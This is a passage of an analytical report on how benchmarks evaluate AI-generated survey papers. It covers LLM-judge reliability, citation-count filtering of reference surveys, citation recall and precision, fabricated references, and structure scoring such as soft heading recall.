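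Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework with Hierarchical Citation Graph for Automated Survey Generation*, collected both kinds of rating for their system, SurveyG. They had GPT-4o score human surveys, SurveyG's surveys and those of a rival system, SurveyForge, on ten computer science topics. They write that the human surveys led on coverage with scores of 90, but in their main results the same judge gives SurveyG an average of 95.7. The critical analysis scores also conflict, with both systems scoring between 70 and 85 in the comparison with human surveys but averaging 91.2 and 88.5 in the main results. The two sets of scores may come from different runs, but it is unclear from them whether GPT-4o preferred the human surveys or the generated ones.

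The experts rated only machine-written surveys, so their ratings don't show whether expert-written ones are better. Two experts per topic scored anonymous surveys, ten from SurveyG and ten from SurveyForge. They preferred SurveyG's full papers 64% of the time. The LLM judge preferred them 61% of the time by score and 72% of the time in direct comparisons. Cohen's kappa, an agreement coefficient, was 0.61 between the judge and the experts for content, and 0.71 between the experts.

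This is decent evidence that the judge can compare two machine-written surveys, but not evidence about how it compares a machine-written survey with a human one. If GPT-4o gave every machine-written text ten undeserved points, it would still pick the same winners between SurveyG and SurveyForge.

Detecting such a bias would require the experts and the judge to score both kinds of text. Suppose the experts rate the human surveys five points above the generated ones on average, and the judge rates them five points below. The judge then favors machine prose by ten points relative to the experts. This calculation works whichever surveys are better, because it compares the experts' gap with the judge's.

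Without such data, we can only compare results from separate studies. The PhD students preferred human surveys to those of SurveyAgent-HKA, while the judge in *SurveyBench* preferred the surveys of four other systems to human ones. A bias toward machine prose is therefore plausible but unproven for survey papers, since differences in the topics, systems or criteria would also produce this pattern.

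LLM judges also disagree so much about absolute scores that a single number for human surveys means little. For critical analysis, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave surveys generated by AutoSurvey, an older system, an average of 45.8, while GPT-4o gave them 82.3. A score of 90 for human surveys would therefore be much more remarkable from Claude than from GPT-4o.

Nguyen and colleagues made one comparison that depends less on a judge's taste. They used a language model trained to decide whether one text supports another to check whether the cited papers backed up the claims that cited them. In the human surveys, 86% of the citations did, compared with 78% in SurveyG's. The share of claims with adequate support was almost the same, at 93% and 91%. The checking model makes mistakes, but there is no obvious reason it would make more of them on machine prose. Human surveys still seem to have been the better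 standard for citing papers accurately, even if it isn't clear that they were better overall.

### References that people may not have written

All of these comparisons assume that a person wrote the human text. That was only partly true of Zouhar and Bojar's weakest Czech translation. Survey benchmarks could have the same problem on a larger scale, because many of them rely on arXiv, where researchers post papers, often before peer review.

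In *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers*, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2025) collected 10,063 computer science papers posted to arXiv between 2020 and 2024 whose titles marked them as surveys or reviews. They scored the papers with a program that estimates how likely a text is to be machine-written. The average score rose sharply after 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. The number of authors who posted more than three surveys in a month with fewer than two collaborators also grew every year. Some papers contained phrases such as "as an AI language model", apparently left in by mistake.

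The surveys also became more alike. In the samples Lin and colleagues compared, surveys on similar topics shared less than 40% of their references before 2022 and more than 60% afterwards. The similarity of their abstracts, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, rose from 0.60 in 2022 to 0.84 in 2023, then fell to 0.80 in 2024.

We can't easily estimate from this how many surveys are machine-written, because AI detectors make errors and can't reliably distinguish a survey that a model wrote from one that a researcher wrote and a model polished. Lin and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other detectors, and both showed faster growth after 2022. But one also showed the score rising by 23% between 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so some of the increase must have other causes. The growing overlap in references could partly reflect a change of subject, since many recent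 surveys are about language models, a young field in which everyone cites the same well-known papers. Lin and colleagues are also openly arguing for a policy. Their evidence makes it very likely that recent surveys as a group contain a substantial amount of machine writing, but it can't be used to identify which surveys contain it.

arXiv has since tightened its rules. On October 31, 2025, it announced that its computer science section would accept review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had accepted them through peer review. It explained that it was receiving hundreds of review articles a month and that most of them were little more than annotated bibliographies.

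For building a reference set, the rule helps more with quality than with authorship. Peer reviewers can reject a shallow survey, but they usually can't tell whether a person or a model drafted a good one. The rule also leaves in place the surveys posted between the release of ChatGPT and October 2025, and benchmarks are likely to use many of these because they favor current topics. All five of the pairs that *SurveyAgent-HKA* describes in detail are about large language models, so their human authors could probably have used one. Nothing suggests that they did, but benchmark designers can't assume that they didn't.

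A partly machine-written reference distorts a similarity score much as translationese does. Language models tend to produce similar texts, so a system can score higher because it writes like the model that drafted the reference. The distortion would be worst if the two were versions of the same model. Partly machine-written references also weaken comparisons between people and machines. If a language model wrote half of the "human" surveys, a finding that generated surveys are about as good as human ones would rest partly on comparing machines with machines.

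An evaluator could avoid the problem by using only surveys written before ChatGPT. But these leave out recent work and are more likely to be in the systems' training data. A less drastic option is to split the reference set by date and rank the systems separately on each part. If a system does much better with references from 2023 onwards, it may be because those references share machine writing habits with its output, though the newer topics could also explain the difference.

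A reference written with a machine's help can still be good. When the doctors edited model answers, the results were better than what they wrote alone. An evaluator needs to know whether the reference is good and whether someone competent has checked it. Having raters judge it blind alongside the systems' outputs tests its quality directly. If the reference loses, an expert could correct the text that beat it and use that as the new reference, but this would favor whichever system wrote the original draft.

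## Does a high citation count identify a good reference?

Experts would need a long time to rate thousands of candidate references blind, so people who build survey benchmarks usually start with citation counts. They assume that researchers cite the surveys they find useful, so a survey with many citations has satisfied many expert readers.

For *SurGE*, Su and colleagues considered only surveys from 2020 to 2024 with at least 20 citations. *DeepSurvey-Bench* varies its citation thresholds by publication year, because a good recent survey may not have had time to collect many citations. *SciSage* (Shi, Kou and colleagues, 2025) defined quality as recent publication plus a high citation count, and people with graduate training in computer science then picked 46 surveys by hand for its benchmark, SurveyScope. Sun and colleagues also filtered candidates by citations, and the experts who chose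 reference surveys for *SurveyG* (2025) used citation impact as one of four criteria.

*SurveyForge* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) seems to have relied more on judgment. Doctoral-level researchers chose about 100 surveys for its benchmark, which is also called SurveyBench but is separate from the one by Sun and colleagues.

The resulting sets have similar citation counts. *DeepSurvey-Bench* reports an average of 196 citations per survey for SurveyScope, 220 for Yan and colleagues' SurveyBench, 235 for its own set and 276 for SurGE. This may be because good surveys attract citations, so any method that selects good surveys also selects well-cited ones, or because experts tend to choose surveys they have heard of.

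These averages overstate how often the typical survey is cited. Shi and colleagues report an even higher average for SurveyScope, 322, perhaps because they used a different citation database. But only 52% of its surveys had more than 100 citations, and a few with very high counts, up to 2,184, pull up the average. *Tell Me How to Survey* (2021) shows the same imbalance among 9,321 survey papers, of which 17.8% had no citations and 5.3% had more than 500.

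### Citations and expert opinion

Most research on whether citations reflect quality concerns ordinary research articles. *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* (Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues, 2022) compares the quality scores of 87,739 journal articles with their citation counts, adjusted for field and year. The scores come from the UK's Research Excellence Framework, a national exercise in which more than 1,000 experts in 34 fields rate research from one star to four for originality, significance and rigour.

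Articles with more citations tended to have better scores in every field, but the correlation ranged from 0.02 to 0.57. It was highest in chemistry, and physics, biology and medicine were also near the top. Mathematics had a correlation of 0.35. Engineering and the social sciences were mostly in the middle, and the arts and humanities were lowest. The figures depend partly on how fields are defined. Under two other classifications, the correlation for chemistry fell to 0.40 and 0.42, while the correlation for mathematics hardly changed.

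If citations and quality both followed a bell curve, choosing the more cited of two random articles from the same field as a reference would pick the better one about 70% of the time in chemistry, 62% in mathematics and 51% in the field with the lowest correlation, compared with 50% for choosing at random.

Thelwall and colleagues also looked for a citation count above which every article is excellent. They checked whether the 25 articles with the highest adjusted counts in each field all had four stars. This wasn't true in any field, though seven came close. They conclude that in most fields even an extremely highly cited article is likely to fall short of four stars. If the same is true of surveys, raising SurGE's minimum from 20 citations to 500 would not make every reference excellent.

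A high citation count might not help much in identifying a good reference. Average scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the citation count, so the expected gain in quality from 20 citations to 200 is about the same as from 200 to 2,000. Ten extra citations are therefore nearly meaningless for a survey that already has 500, though they are informative for one that has five.

These data have limits. In 11 of the 34 fields, reviewers who disagreed could consult citation data, which may have raised the correlations a little. Researchers also submit their best work, so the data contain few poor articles. Citations might be better at separating poor work from decent work than decent from excellent. Most importantly for this report, the exercise excludes review articles, so the data contain no survey papers.

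Among famous papers, citation counts seem to be even less informative. *Quantifying perceived impact of scientific publications* (Radicchi, Weissman and Bollen, 2016) surveyed 1,819 researchers at three American universities, who chose which of two papers had influenced their own research more. They saw titles, authors, journals and years, but no citation counts. When both papers were among the ten most cited works in their own reference lists, they chose the one with more citations 51% of the time. Even a gap of more than a thousand citations made little difference. When they had written both papers themselves, they chose the one with more citations 61% of the time, and almost 75% of the time if the counts differed by 50 or more.

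Radicchi and colleagues conclude that citations match expert opinion when the experts have full information and no bias. People certainly know their own papers best. But they probably also know which of them has the most citations, and this could have influenced their choices. The papers differ too, since someone's own work usually includes failures as well as successes, while the most cited works in a reference list are all successes. A benchmark designer choosing among surveys that have passed a threshold is in a similar position to the researchers who did little better than chance. (They were judging influence on their own work, though, which is not the same as quality.)

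A citation threshold can also exclude good work. *Mathematical Reviews* reviews almost everything published in mathematics and singles out some articles as especially important soon after they appear. In *Citations versus expert opinions*, Smolinsky, Sage and colleagues (2020) compared these articles with the most cited ones and found that the two groups were largely different. They also discuss data on 1.7 million publications, about 38,000 of which had a recommendation from an expert on a website for biologists and medical researchers. Of the most cited 1%, 26% had a recommendation, compared with 2% of the rest.

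So picking only from the top 1% would give a far better collection than picking at random. But that 1% contained 12% of the recommended publications, although it was large enough to hold 45% of them. Some of the recommended publications outside it may have been no better than many without a recommendation, because the experts on this website choose what to read. Even so, a citation threshold can exclude most of the work that experts would have picked.

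One reason is that citations reflect only part of what experts mean by quality. *Do bibliometrics introduce gender, institutional or interdisciplinary biases into research evaluations?* (2022), by the group that ran the UK study, points out that citations probably reflect significance more than rigour or originality. It mentions research on psychology and dementia in which the thoroughness of an article's methods section had almost no relationship with its citations. In a survey paper, rigour would mean comparing studies carefully and questioning their results. If the same pattern holds for surveys, a citation threshold selects those that many people find useful, not necessarily those with the best analysis.

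### Annotators who can see the count

Most benchmark designers have annotators check the surveys that pass the filter. This check is more valuable if the annotators form their own opinions, and an experiment suggests that knowing a paper's citation count makes this harder.

Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020), in *Status drives how we cite*, asked 9,380 researchers about papers they had cited. The researchers rated each paper against others in its field for overall quality, validity, significance, generalizability and novelty. In a random 15% of cases, they first saw the paper's citation count and its rank in the field. For papers in the bottom half of the ranking, this information lowered every rating, though the drop in validity could have been due to chance. For papers in the top half, it had no substantial effect. When Teplitskiy and colleagues instead assumed that the effect changed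 steadily with rank, they estimated that showing the count lowered the overall rating of about 90% of papers.

SurGE's annotators judged each survey's citation impact along with its content, so they presumably knew the count. They spent about ten minutes on each paper, which is enough to look through the headings and bibliography of a typical survey but not to follow its argument, so they may have treated the count as a sign of quality. They could easily have passed over a survey with an excellent analysis but only 22 citations.

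We don't know how large the effect was. It may have been small, because the threshold had removed the least cited surveys. But Teplitskiy and colleagues' participants knew the papers well enough to have cited them, and the researchers suspect that a citation count has more influence on people seeing a paper for the first time.

Under the *DeepSurvey-Bench* instructions, annotators received the survey and an excerpt with the passages most relevant to its academic value, but no citation count. Annotators may still have recognized famous surveys. But hiding the count has no downside, and there is little reason to let it influence the ratings after using it to filter surveys.

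### Why survey papers collect citations

One survey can have more citations than another for reasons that have little to do with quality, the simplest of which is age. With a flat minimum of 20 citations, a survey from early 2020 has had almost five more years to qualify than one from late 2024. This favors surveys that predate ChatGPT, with the accidental benefit of excluding some machine-written text. Thresholds that vary by year largely solve the age problem. Similarly, when SurveyForge looks for papers to cite, it groups them into two-year periods and keeps the most cited from each.

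Thresholds that vary by year don't correct for the size of a field. Thelwall and colleagues' adjustment does both:

adjusted count = ln(1 + citations) ÷ average of ln(1 + citations) for the same field and year

Suppose a survey on language models has 150 citations in a field where the average logarithm is 3.9, which corresponds to about 50 citations. A survey on repairing battery cathodes has only 15, but the average in its field is 1.8, or about five citations. Their adjusted counts are 1.3 and 1.5, so the cathode survey is more successful relative to its field. A minimum of 20 citations would exclude it and keep the language model survey. In an earlier analysis of about 25,000 articles that Thelwall and colleagues describe, expert scores correlated at 0.3 with field-adjusted counts and only 0.2 with raw ones.

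A paper's fame also brings it more citations. Teplitskiy and colleagues found that researchers discover highly cited papers earlier in their projects and hear about them more often from colleagues. The first survey of a new topic may therefore have more citations than a better one long after the better one is written.

Finally, authors may cite a survey because it is convenient. Someone who writes that there are many ways to recycle a battery can cite one survey instead of thirty papers, perhaps after reading only its abstract. Teplitskiy and colleagues don't report separate figures for surveys, but their results for papers in general make this plausible. Researchers told them that 54% of the works they had cited had only a minor or very minor influence on their research. The researchers had found about 42% of them after the early stages of the project, and they tended to know these late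 finds less well.

Citations to highly cited papers were more likely to indicate a major influence. The chance rose from about 6% for papers with one citation to 16% for papers with 1,000, so roughly five in six citations to the latter still don't indicate a major influence. The share might be different for surveys, since researchers often use them to find their way around a field rather than to choose a method.

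If convenience matters as much for surveys as this suggests, broad introductions probably get more citations than narrow, critical surveys. A reference set chosen by citation count would then over-represent broad introductions.

Direct evidence about survey papers is scarce, but the construction of *DeepSurvey-Bench* provides some. A search for words such as "survey" and "review" in titles, combined with the citation thresholds, produced about 1,100 candidates. More than half were not literature reviews, and others had unusable text, which left about 450. Three graduate students then scored each of these for academic value on a scale from 1 to 5. About three in five were excluded because they did not receive an average of at least 4 from every student.

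This was a strict test, and many of the surveys that failed were probably decent. Still, it shows that surveys that pass a citation threshold often aren't good references by expert standards. It can't show whether the threshold helped, because the students rated no surveys below it. If only a tenth of those would have passed the test, the threshold was useful, but if two in five would have, it did nothing for quality.

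### What human screening can repair

*DeepSurvey-Bench* criticizes earlier benchmarks for relying on citation counts but begins its own selection with them, which is reasonable. A citation threshold can be applied to thousands of papers in minutes, and it removes those that nobody has found worth citing. In a field where hundreds of new reviews appear every month, some filtering is necessary before people start reading. A designer who needs 50 good references may not mind losing 500 others, as long as annotators check what remains.

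The surveys that pass both steps can be good enough to serve as references. Shi and colleagues had evaluators with master's degrees in computer science compare ten human-written surveys with versions generated by the team's system. The evaluators preferred the human survey on seven topics and the generated one on one, with no clear winner on the other two. They preferred the generated survey on reasoning in language models, where they considered the human one too narrow. A blind check of the reference set could have caught this problem before anyone used the survey as a standard.

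Screening can therefore remove popular surveys that aren't very good, but the annotators never see the surveys that the citation threshold has already excluded. They would miss the cathode survey with 15 citations, however good it is.

Excluding these surveys biases the benchmark toward popular topics, because they are more likely to be recent, specialized or from small fields. Popular topics are probably also the easiest for a system, since there is plenty of literature to retrieve and the underlying model may have been trained on several existing surveys. A system's scores could therefore overstate how well it writes about topics that have no good survey yet, which is where researchers would benefit most from one.

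Benchmark designers could test a citation threshold by adding a random sample of surveys from below it to the ones annotators review, with all citation counts hidden. At SurGE's pace of ten minutes per paper, two annotators would need about 33 hours in total for 100 extra surveys. At the 60 yuan an hour that Su and colleagues paid, this would cost 2,000 yuan, or less than $300. If the annotators accepted these surveys almost as often as the highly cited ones, the designers could lower the threshold or drop it. If the annotators accepted them far less often, that would be evidence that the threshold improves the reference set, and the designers could still add the accepted surveys to it.

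## Should a generated survey cite the same papers as a human one?

Once benchmark designers have chosen a human survey, they can use its bibliography as well as its text. The usual score is citation recall:

citation recall = (papers that both surveys cite) ÷ (papers that the human survey cites)

Citation recall takes little compute and needs no judge, and leaving out an important paper is a fault in a survey. But a full score requires the system to cite every paper the human survey cites, including those that other papers could easily have replaced.

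Suppose two teams of specialists write surveys of battery recycling. The first cites 100 papers, the second cites 80, and 30 papers appear in both. With the second survey as the reference, the first has a recall of 30/80, or 0.375. With the first as the reference, the second has a recall of 30/100, or 0.30. Both surveys may be excellent. A system with a recall of 0.35 would score about as well as a specialist, though a reader might conclude from the score that it missed two-thirds of the literature.

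### How much human bibliographies overlap

To interpret a recall score, an evaluator needs to know how human surveys score against each other. Nobody seems to have measured this directly for many pairs of surveys on the same topic. The best guide is probably Lin and colleagues' finding that surveys on similar topics from before ChatGPT shared less than 40% of their references.

The benchmark that Yan and colleagues built for SurveyForge lists important papers for each topic, drawn from about ten human surveys per topic. Their "reference coverage" is the share of a survey's own references that appear on this list, so it measures precision instead of recall. High-quality human surveys scored 0.63, so more than a third of their references were not on the list. They take this score as evidence that the list is reliable. It also shows that a score of 1 is not a sensible target, since good human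 surveys don't come near it.

*SurveyGraph* (Yuan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) recomputed this score from published bibliographies and got 0.629 for the human surveys and 0.465 for SurveyForge's. SurveyForge therefore scores about three-quarters as high as the human surveys, although comparing it only with the maximum of 1 would make it seem to choose papers badly more than half the time.

A second test by Yuan and colleagues reveals a weakness of precision. They had their own program collect papers on four topics with a budget of only eight papers, and it averaged 0.521. For one topic, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation, it scored a perfect 1. A handful of famous papers can therefore beat a thorough human bibliography on this measure, because the score takes no account of what is missing. (Yuan and colleagues present this as a test of collecting papers, not of writing surveys.)

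### Where the human references get lost

Recall does reflect missing references, and it was very low on *SurGE*. The six systems Su and colleagues tested recovered between 2% and 9% of the human references. The human surveys cite 66 papers on average, so the worst system found one or two per survey and the best about six.

Su and colleagues could not get about 30% of the references for their collection of a million papers, mostly because those papers were in closed-access journals or other restricted venues. It is unclear whether the missing references still count in the score's denominator. If they do, no system could score above about 0.70.

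To find out what else went wrong, Su and colleagues tested the search program on its own. They had trained it on the bibliographies of human surveys, which suited it to the task. Its first 1,000 results for a topic contained 68% of the human references, compared with 27% for an ordinary keyword search. Because the systems scored under 10%, Su and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is the systems' ability to select and synthesize papers.

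However, the systems received only the first 100 of those 1,000 results. These contained 37% of the human references, so the systems' recall could not exceed 0.37. For an average survey, about 42 of the 66 human references were not in the 100 results, and the best system left out about 18 of the 24 that were.

Improving selection may still help more than improving search. The best system cited about 24% of the human references it received. At that rate, a perfect search would raise its recall to 0.24, while perfect selection from the existing 100 papers would raise it to 0.37. Su and colleagues' conclusion therefore still holds, but the margin is much smaller than the contrast between 68% and 9% suggests. The two recalls would be nearly equal if the search figures exclude the unavailable references and the systems' figures include them.

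What looks like poor selection could also be the result of short bibliographies. A program that picked 24 of the 100 papers at random would cite about six of the human references, as many as the best system did. Su and colleagues' results don't include the number of papers each system cited, so we can't tell whether the systems selected papers poorly or just cited too few.

### What recall is a proxy for

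Su and colleagues anticipate the objection that no bibliography is complete. They call the human survey's citations the best available proxy for expert consensus on a topic's core literature, and they consider recall of those citations a practical measure of whether a system can identify that literature.

This defense is reasonable for papers that nearly every expert would cite. But one team's bibliography is not a consensus, and recall gives the same weight to a paper that the survey discusses for a page and one that it mentions in passing. *Tell Me How to Survey* accounts for this difference by scoring reading lists against three versions of each human bibliography, which contain the papers that the survey cites at least once, at least twice and at least three times. A system that misses many of the papers cited at least three times has probably missed something important.

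Evaluators could also combine several surveys. In the battery example, the 30 papers that both teams cite are a better guess at the core literature than either full list. If a generated survey cites 27 of them and none of the teams' other references, its recall is 0.27 or 0.34 against the full lists but 0.90 against the shared papers. The 0.90 figure is the most relevant to Su and colleagues' purpose.

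### Short bibliographies and different tastes

Evidence that length matters comes from Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *ReportBench*. They took 100 peer-reviewed surveys, which cite 153 papers on average, and had a language model write a research request that each survey would answer. They then gave the requests to two commercial research tools and to four language models with web search, and obtained these averages:

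| System | Papers cited | Precision | Recall | Cited statements that match the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 9.9 | 0.385 | 0.033 | 79% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 32.4 | 0.145 | 0.036 | 73% |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.3 | 0.299 | 0.031 | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.7 | 0.337 | 0.021 | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.5 | 0.237 | 0.012 | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.3 | 0.269 | 0.010 | 59% |

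A report with ten references can recover at most ten of the 153 in a human survey, a recall of 0.065. OpenAI's tool reached about half that recall. Gemini Deep Research cited three times as many papers, but its recall was almost the same. Li and colleagues treat recall as a secondary signal, partly because many references in a human survey support the same or overlapping statements. *Lacuna* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for 25 machine learning topics, where expert surveys cited about 140 papers and research tools only 6 to 16.

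Systems also choose different papers than humans do when length is not a constraint. *SurveyGen* (Bao, Nayeem and colleagues, 2025) compared machine and human choices for 120 highly cited surveys in biology, medicine, psychology and computer science. Its system picks as many papers as the human survey cites, but recovered only 17.7% of the human references. A simpler search for papers similar to the topic recovered 6.9%.

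Some of the differences were systematic. Human authors mostly cited papers from the preceding decade, while a model working from memory often missed recent research and favored papers with few citations. Bao and colleagues' system, which ranks papers partly by their citations and by the standing of their authors and journals, came closer to the human choices. Its recall would rise whether it found better papers or only imitated a preference for well-known ones.

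Having the same references as a human survey doesn't guarantee similar content either. Bao and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the human survey's references and outline, and its text covered 55% of the human survey's key points. With references from their system and an outline the model wrote itself, it covered 50%. The model saw only the abstracts of the cited papers, which must have limited its coverage.

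### When the bibliography enters an accuracy score

*SurGE* also uses the human bibliography to measure whether citations are accurate. For each citation, a language model reads the cited paper's title and abstract and judges whether the paper is relevant to the survey, whether it is relevant to the section, and whether it supports the sentence that cites it. Each judgment gives 1, 0.5 or 0 points. However, any cited paper that is in the human bibliography automatically gets 1 point for relevance to the survey.

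Two equally relevant papers can therefore get different scores because the human authors happened to cite only one of them. Su and colleagues' results suggest that this may matter:

| System | Recall | Relevant to the survey | Supports the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SurveyForge | 0.087 | 0.472 | 0.477 |
| Search and summarize, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.078 | 0.468 | 0.412 |
| StepSurvey | 0.063 | 0.458 | 0.464 |
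| Search and summarize, GPT-4o | 0.042 | 0.453 | 0.323 |
| AutoSurvey | 0.035 | 0.362 | 0.487 |
| Search and summarize, Qwen 2.5 | 0.021 | 0.286 | 0.250 |

Scoring citations by relevance to the survey ranks the six systems in exactly the same order as recall. Scoring them by whether they support the sentence, which gives no automatic credit, ranks AutoSurvey first instead of fifth. Relevance and recall are not independent evidence, because the relevance score gives some citations credit without checking them. The two rankings could match even without that credit, since a system that finds relevant papers should do well on both measures. Running the relevance check on every citation would show how much of the agreement comes from the automatic credit.

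A second rule gives zero points to any cited paper outside the benchmark's collection, on the assumption that the system invented it. This assumption is fairly safe when systems can only search the collection. But a system that searches the open web could lose points for citing a real paper in a closed journal, since Su and colleagues often couldn't get such papers.

### Newer papers and invented ones

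A human bibliography also goes out of date. If a system writes a survey in 2026 and the human reference dates from 2022, papers published after 2022 can't match any in the reference. A generated survey that cites 100 papers, 60 of them too new to match, has a precision of at most 0.40, however good those 60 are. Its recall may also fall if the newer papers replace older ones.

Li and colleagues deal with this by putting a cutoff date in each request. *Tell Me How to Survey* similarly ignores papers published after the human survey. This makes the comparison fairer, but the benchmark then can't reward a system for covering recent work, which is a common reason to want a new survey.

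The cutoff is also hard to enforce. Li and colleagues found that some models retrieved the survey the request was based on despite the cutoff, so they added an instruction not to cite that survey. A model could still read it and copy its bibliography, achieving high recall without any skill at finding literature.

Some cited papers might not exist. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, examined 50 surveys about language models posted to arXiv between September 2025 and January 2026. An earlier version of the study reported that 17% of their citations could not be traced to a source. The corrected version found 13 fabricated references among the 9,012 that could be checked (0.14%), and 11 of those were in two surveys.

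The original figure came mostly from errors in reading PDF files. The program had joined identifiers to the text that followed them, treated pieces of tables as references, and found no citations in 16 of the surveys. None of the 939 citations it flagged were fabricated. For the new version, İlter read the bibliographies from the authors' source files and checked the doubtful cases by hand, with help from an AI assistant.

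Fabricated references are therefore too rare in these surveys to affect recall much. Benchmark designers should worry more about how they extract and match references. Li and colleagues also read the human bibliographies from source files, while *Tell Me How to Survey* extracted its bibliographies from PDFs. Matching by exact title, as *Lacuna* does, misses papers whose titles changed between the first draft and publication. Matching by identifier would wrongly accept two of the fabricated references, which had the correct arXiv number of a real paper but a false list of authors.

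Invented references are a much bigger problem when a language model writes without a search tool. In Bao and colleagues' tests, only 9% to 36% of the references that six models produced from memory were real papers.

### Does the cited paper support the claim?

İlter's audit checked whether the cited papers exist, which doesn't establish that they support what the surveys say about them. Evaluators can check support without a human bibliography by comparing each claim with its source. This method doesn't penalize a system for citing a good paper that the human authors left out.

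In *ReportBench*, GPT-4o picks out every statement with a citation, finds the most relevant passage on the cited page and checks whether the two agree. OpenAI's o3 and OpenAI Deep Research, which uses o3, had almost the same recall, at 0.031 and 0.033, but only 31% of o3's cited statements matched their sources, compared with 79% for Deep Research. A reader relying on the reports would care far more about this difference than about recall. GPT-4o can make mistakes as a checker, but it would have to make far more of them on one system than on the other to produce a gap this large.

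A check on whether a cited paper supports a sentence has to use enough of that paper's text. Yuan and colleagues measured how similar 160 sentences from generated surveys were in meaning to the titles of the papers they cited, and every sentence passed. They then compared each sentence with the title of another paper on the same topic that it did not cite. The cited title was the closer match only 45% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. When they instead measured word overlap with the title, abstract and opening text, the cited paper was the closer match 65% of the time. Word overlap is still weak evidence of support, since a sentence can share many words with a paper that contradicts it. *SurGE*'s check has a related limit, because a paper may well support a claim that its abstract doesn't mention.

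Support checking also can't detect omissions. A battery survey that discusses five papers accurately and ignores everything else would get full marks. Evaluators therefore still need a standard for coverage, and papers that several independent human surveys cite are a better one than a single bibliography. If a generated survey leaves out one of these papers, an expert could judge whether the omission matters. In the battery example, the survey cited 27 of the 30 shared papers, so the expert would have only three omissions to judge.

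## Which qualities do published benchmarks measure?

Benchmarks for generated surveys rate structure, writing and coverage of the literature, and some also rate critical analysis. They often use the same name for quite different measurements, so their results may not be directly comparable.

Researchers have published at least eight such benchmarks. *SGSimEval* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compared five systems with 80 human-written surveys. *SurveyLens* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, extended the comparison to ten academic disciplines. *SurveyReview* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected surveys with published peer reviews to test automatic judges rather than survey-writing systems.

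| Benchmark | Human surveys | How chosen | Criteria | Who or what scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SurveyBench, Yan and colleagues | About 100, computer science | 20 researchers with doctorates picked them | References; outline; content (structure, relevance, coverage) | Overlap of references; two LLM judges |
| SurveyBench, Sun and colleagues | 20, computer science | Citations and fit with the topic | Outline (coverage, relevance, structure); content (coverage, depth, focus, coherence, fluency); figures and tables; quizzes | LLM judge; a count of figures and tables |
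| SurveyScope, Shi and colleagues | 46, computer science | Recent and highly cited, picked by hand | Language; critical thinking; relevance; structure; references | LLM judge; overlap of references |
| SurGE, Su and colleagues | 205, computer science | At least 20 citations, then two annotators each | Comprehensiveness; citation accuracy; structure; content | Overlap of references and headings; language models |
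| SGSimEval, Guo and colleagues | 80, various fields | Most cited of the previous three years | Outline; content (coverage, structure, relevance, criticalness, language); references | LLM judge; similarity to the human survey |
| *DeepSurvey-Bench* | 178, mixed fields | Citations, then annotators' scores for academic value | Surface quality; seven criteria for academic value | Text overlap; three LLM judges |
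| SurveyLens, Guo and colleagues | 1,000, ten disciplines | Citations, then checks by an LLM and people | Eleven aspects of outline, content and references | LLM judge with a rubric per discipline; similarity to the human survey |
| SurveyReview, Zhang and colleagues | 675, mixed fields | Public peer reviews available | Readability; structure; comprehensiveness; criticalness | Peer reviewers, whose comments annotators turned into scores |

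Two benchmarks are called SurveyBench, and all ten reference surveys in one are among the 20 in the other. Yan and colleagues chose ten popular topics and named one survey per topic as the best. Sun and colleagues started from 127 topics that computer science conferences list as areas of interest, grouped recent papers by subject, and narrowed the list to 20. Because of the overlap, good results on both benchmarks are weaker evidence than good results on two benchmarks with different references.

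SurveyScope also reuses earlier material. Shi and colleagues took 28 of its 46 surveys from two existing test sets, one of them made by AutoSurvey's developers.

### Four ways to score structure

Yan and colleagues have LLM judges score an outline from 0 to 100 for unique topics, balance between sections, clear hierarchy and logical organization. They derived these criteria from computer science conferences' peer review guidelines, which they found too dependent on reviewers' experience for a program to apply. For instance, they turned "topic organization" into one check for duplicate or overlapping headings and another for sections of very uneven length. The outlines of human-written surveys averaged 87.6, and SurveyForge's outlines scored within about a point of that.

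Shi and colleagues report two scores for structure. One rates how smoothly neighboring sections connect. The other, "document-level structure", is the average of three scores that a judge gives after reading only the outline, for organization, thematic coverage and critical thinking. In one test, their system, SciSage, scored 8.7 out of 10 for organization, 8.3 for coverage and 7.4 for critical thinking, which average to about 8.1. Two-thirds of this "structure" score therefore comes from coverage and critical thinking. It is also doubtful whether anyone can judge critical thinking from an outline, since a heading such as "Limitations of current cost estimates" could introduce either a careful critique or a few generic sentences.

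SGSimEval, by Guo and colleagues, checks whether each subheading follows logically from the heading above it. If a battery survey has four subheadings under "Recovering metals" and the judge accepts three, that heading scores 0.75. Headings near the top of the outline count for more in the average. Human surveys scored 91.1 out of 100, and four of the five systems scored higher, up to 97.6.

In SurGE, the judge that Su and colleagues use rates only how closely an outline matches the human one in structure, meaning and wording, so no system could score higher than the human survey. A system with an excellent but different outline would score highly in SGSimEval and poorly in SurGE, and neither score would be wrong, because the two benchmarks measure different qualities.

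### Soft heading recall

Su and colleagues also report a second structure score, soft heading recall, which needs no judge. It is meant to measure how many of the human survey's headings have a counterpart in the generated one, with partial credit for paraphrases. A program turns each heading into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculates the similarity of every pair, where 1 means identical. The score then takes three steps:

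size of a set = sum, over its headings, of 1 ÷ (the heading's total similarity to all headings in the set, including itself)

overlap = size of human set + size of generated set − size of both sets combined

soft heading recall = overlap ÷ size of human set

Suppose the specialists' battery survey has the headings "Recovering cathode metals" and "Costs of recycling", and the generated survey has "Extracting metals from cathodes" and "Battery fires in cars". The first headings of the two surveys have a similarity of 0.8, and all other pairs have a similarity of 0. Each set has a size of 2 because its two headings have nothing in common. In the combined set, the two similar headings count for 1/1.8 each and the other two for 1 each, giving a size of 3.11. The overlap is 2 + 2 − 3.11 = 0.89, and soft heading recall is 0.89/2, or 0.44. If the two similar headings had been identical, recall would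 have been 0.50.

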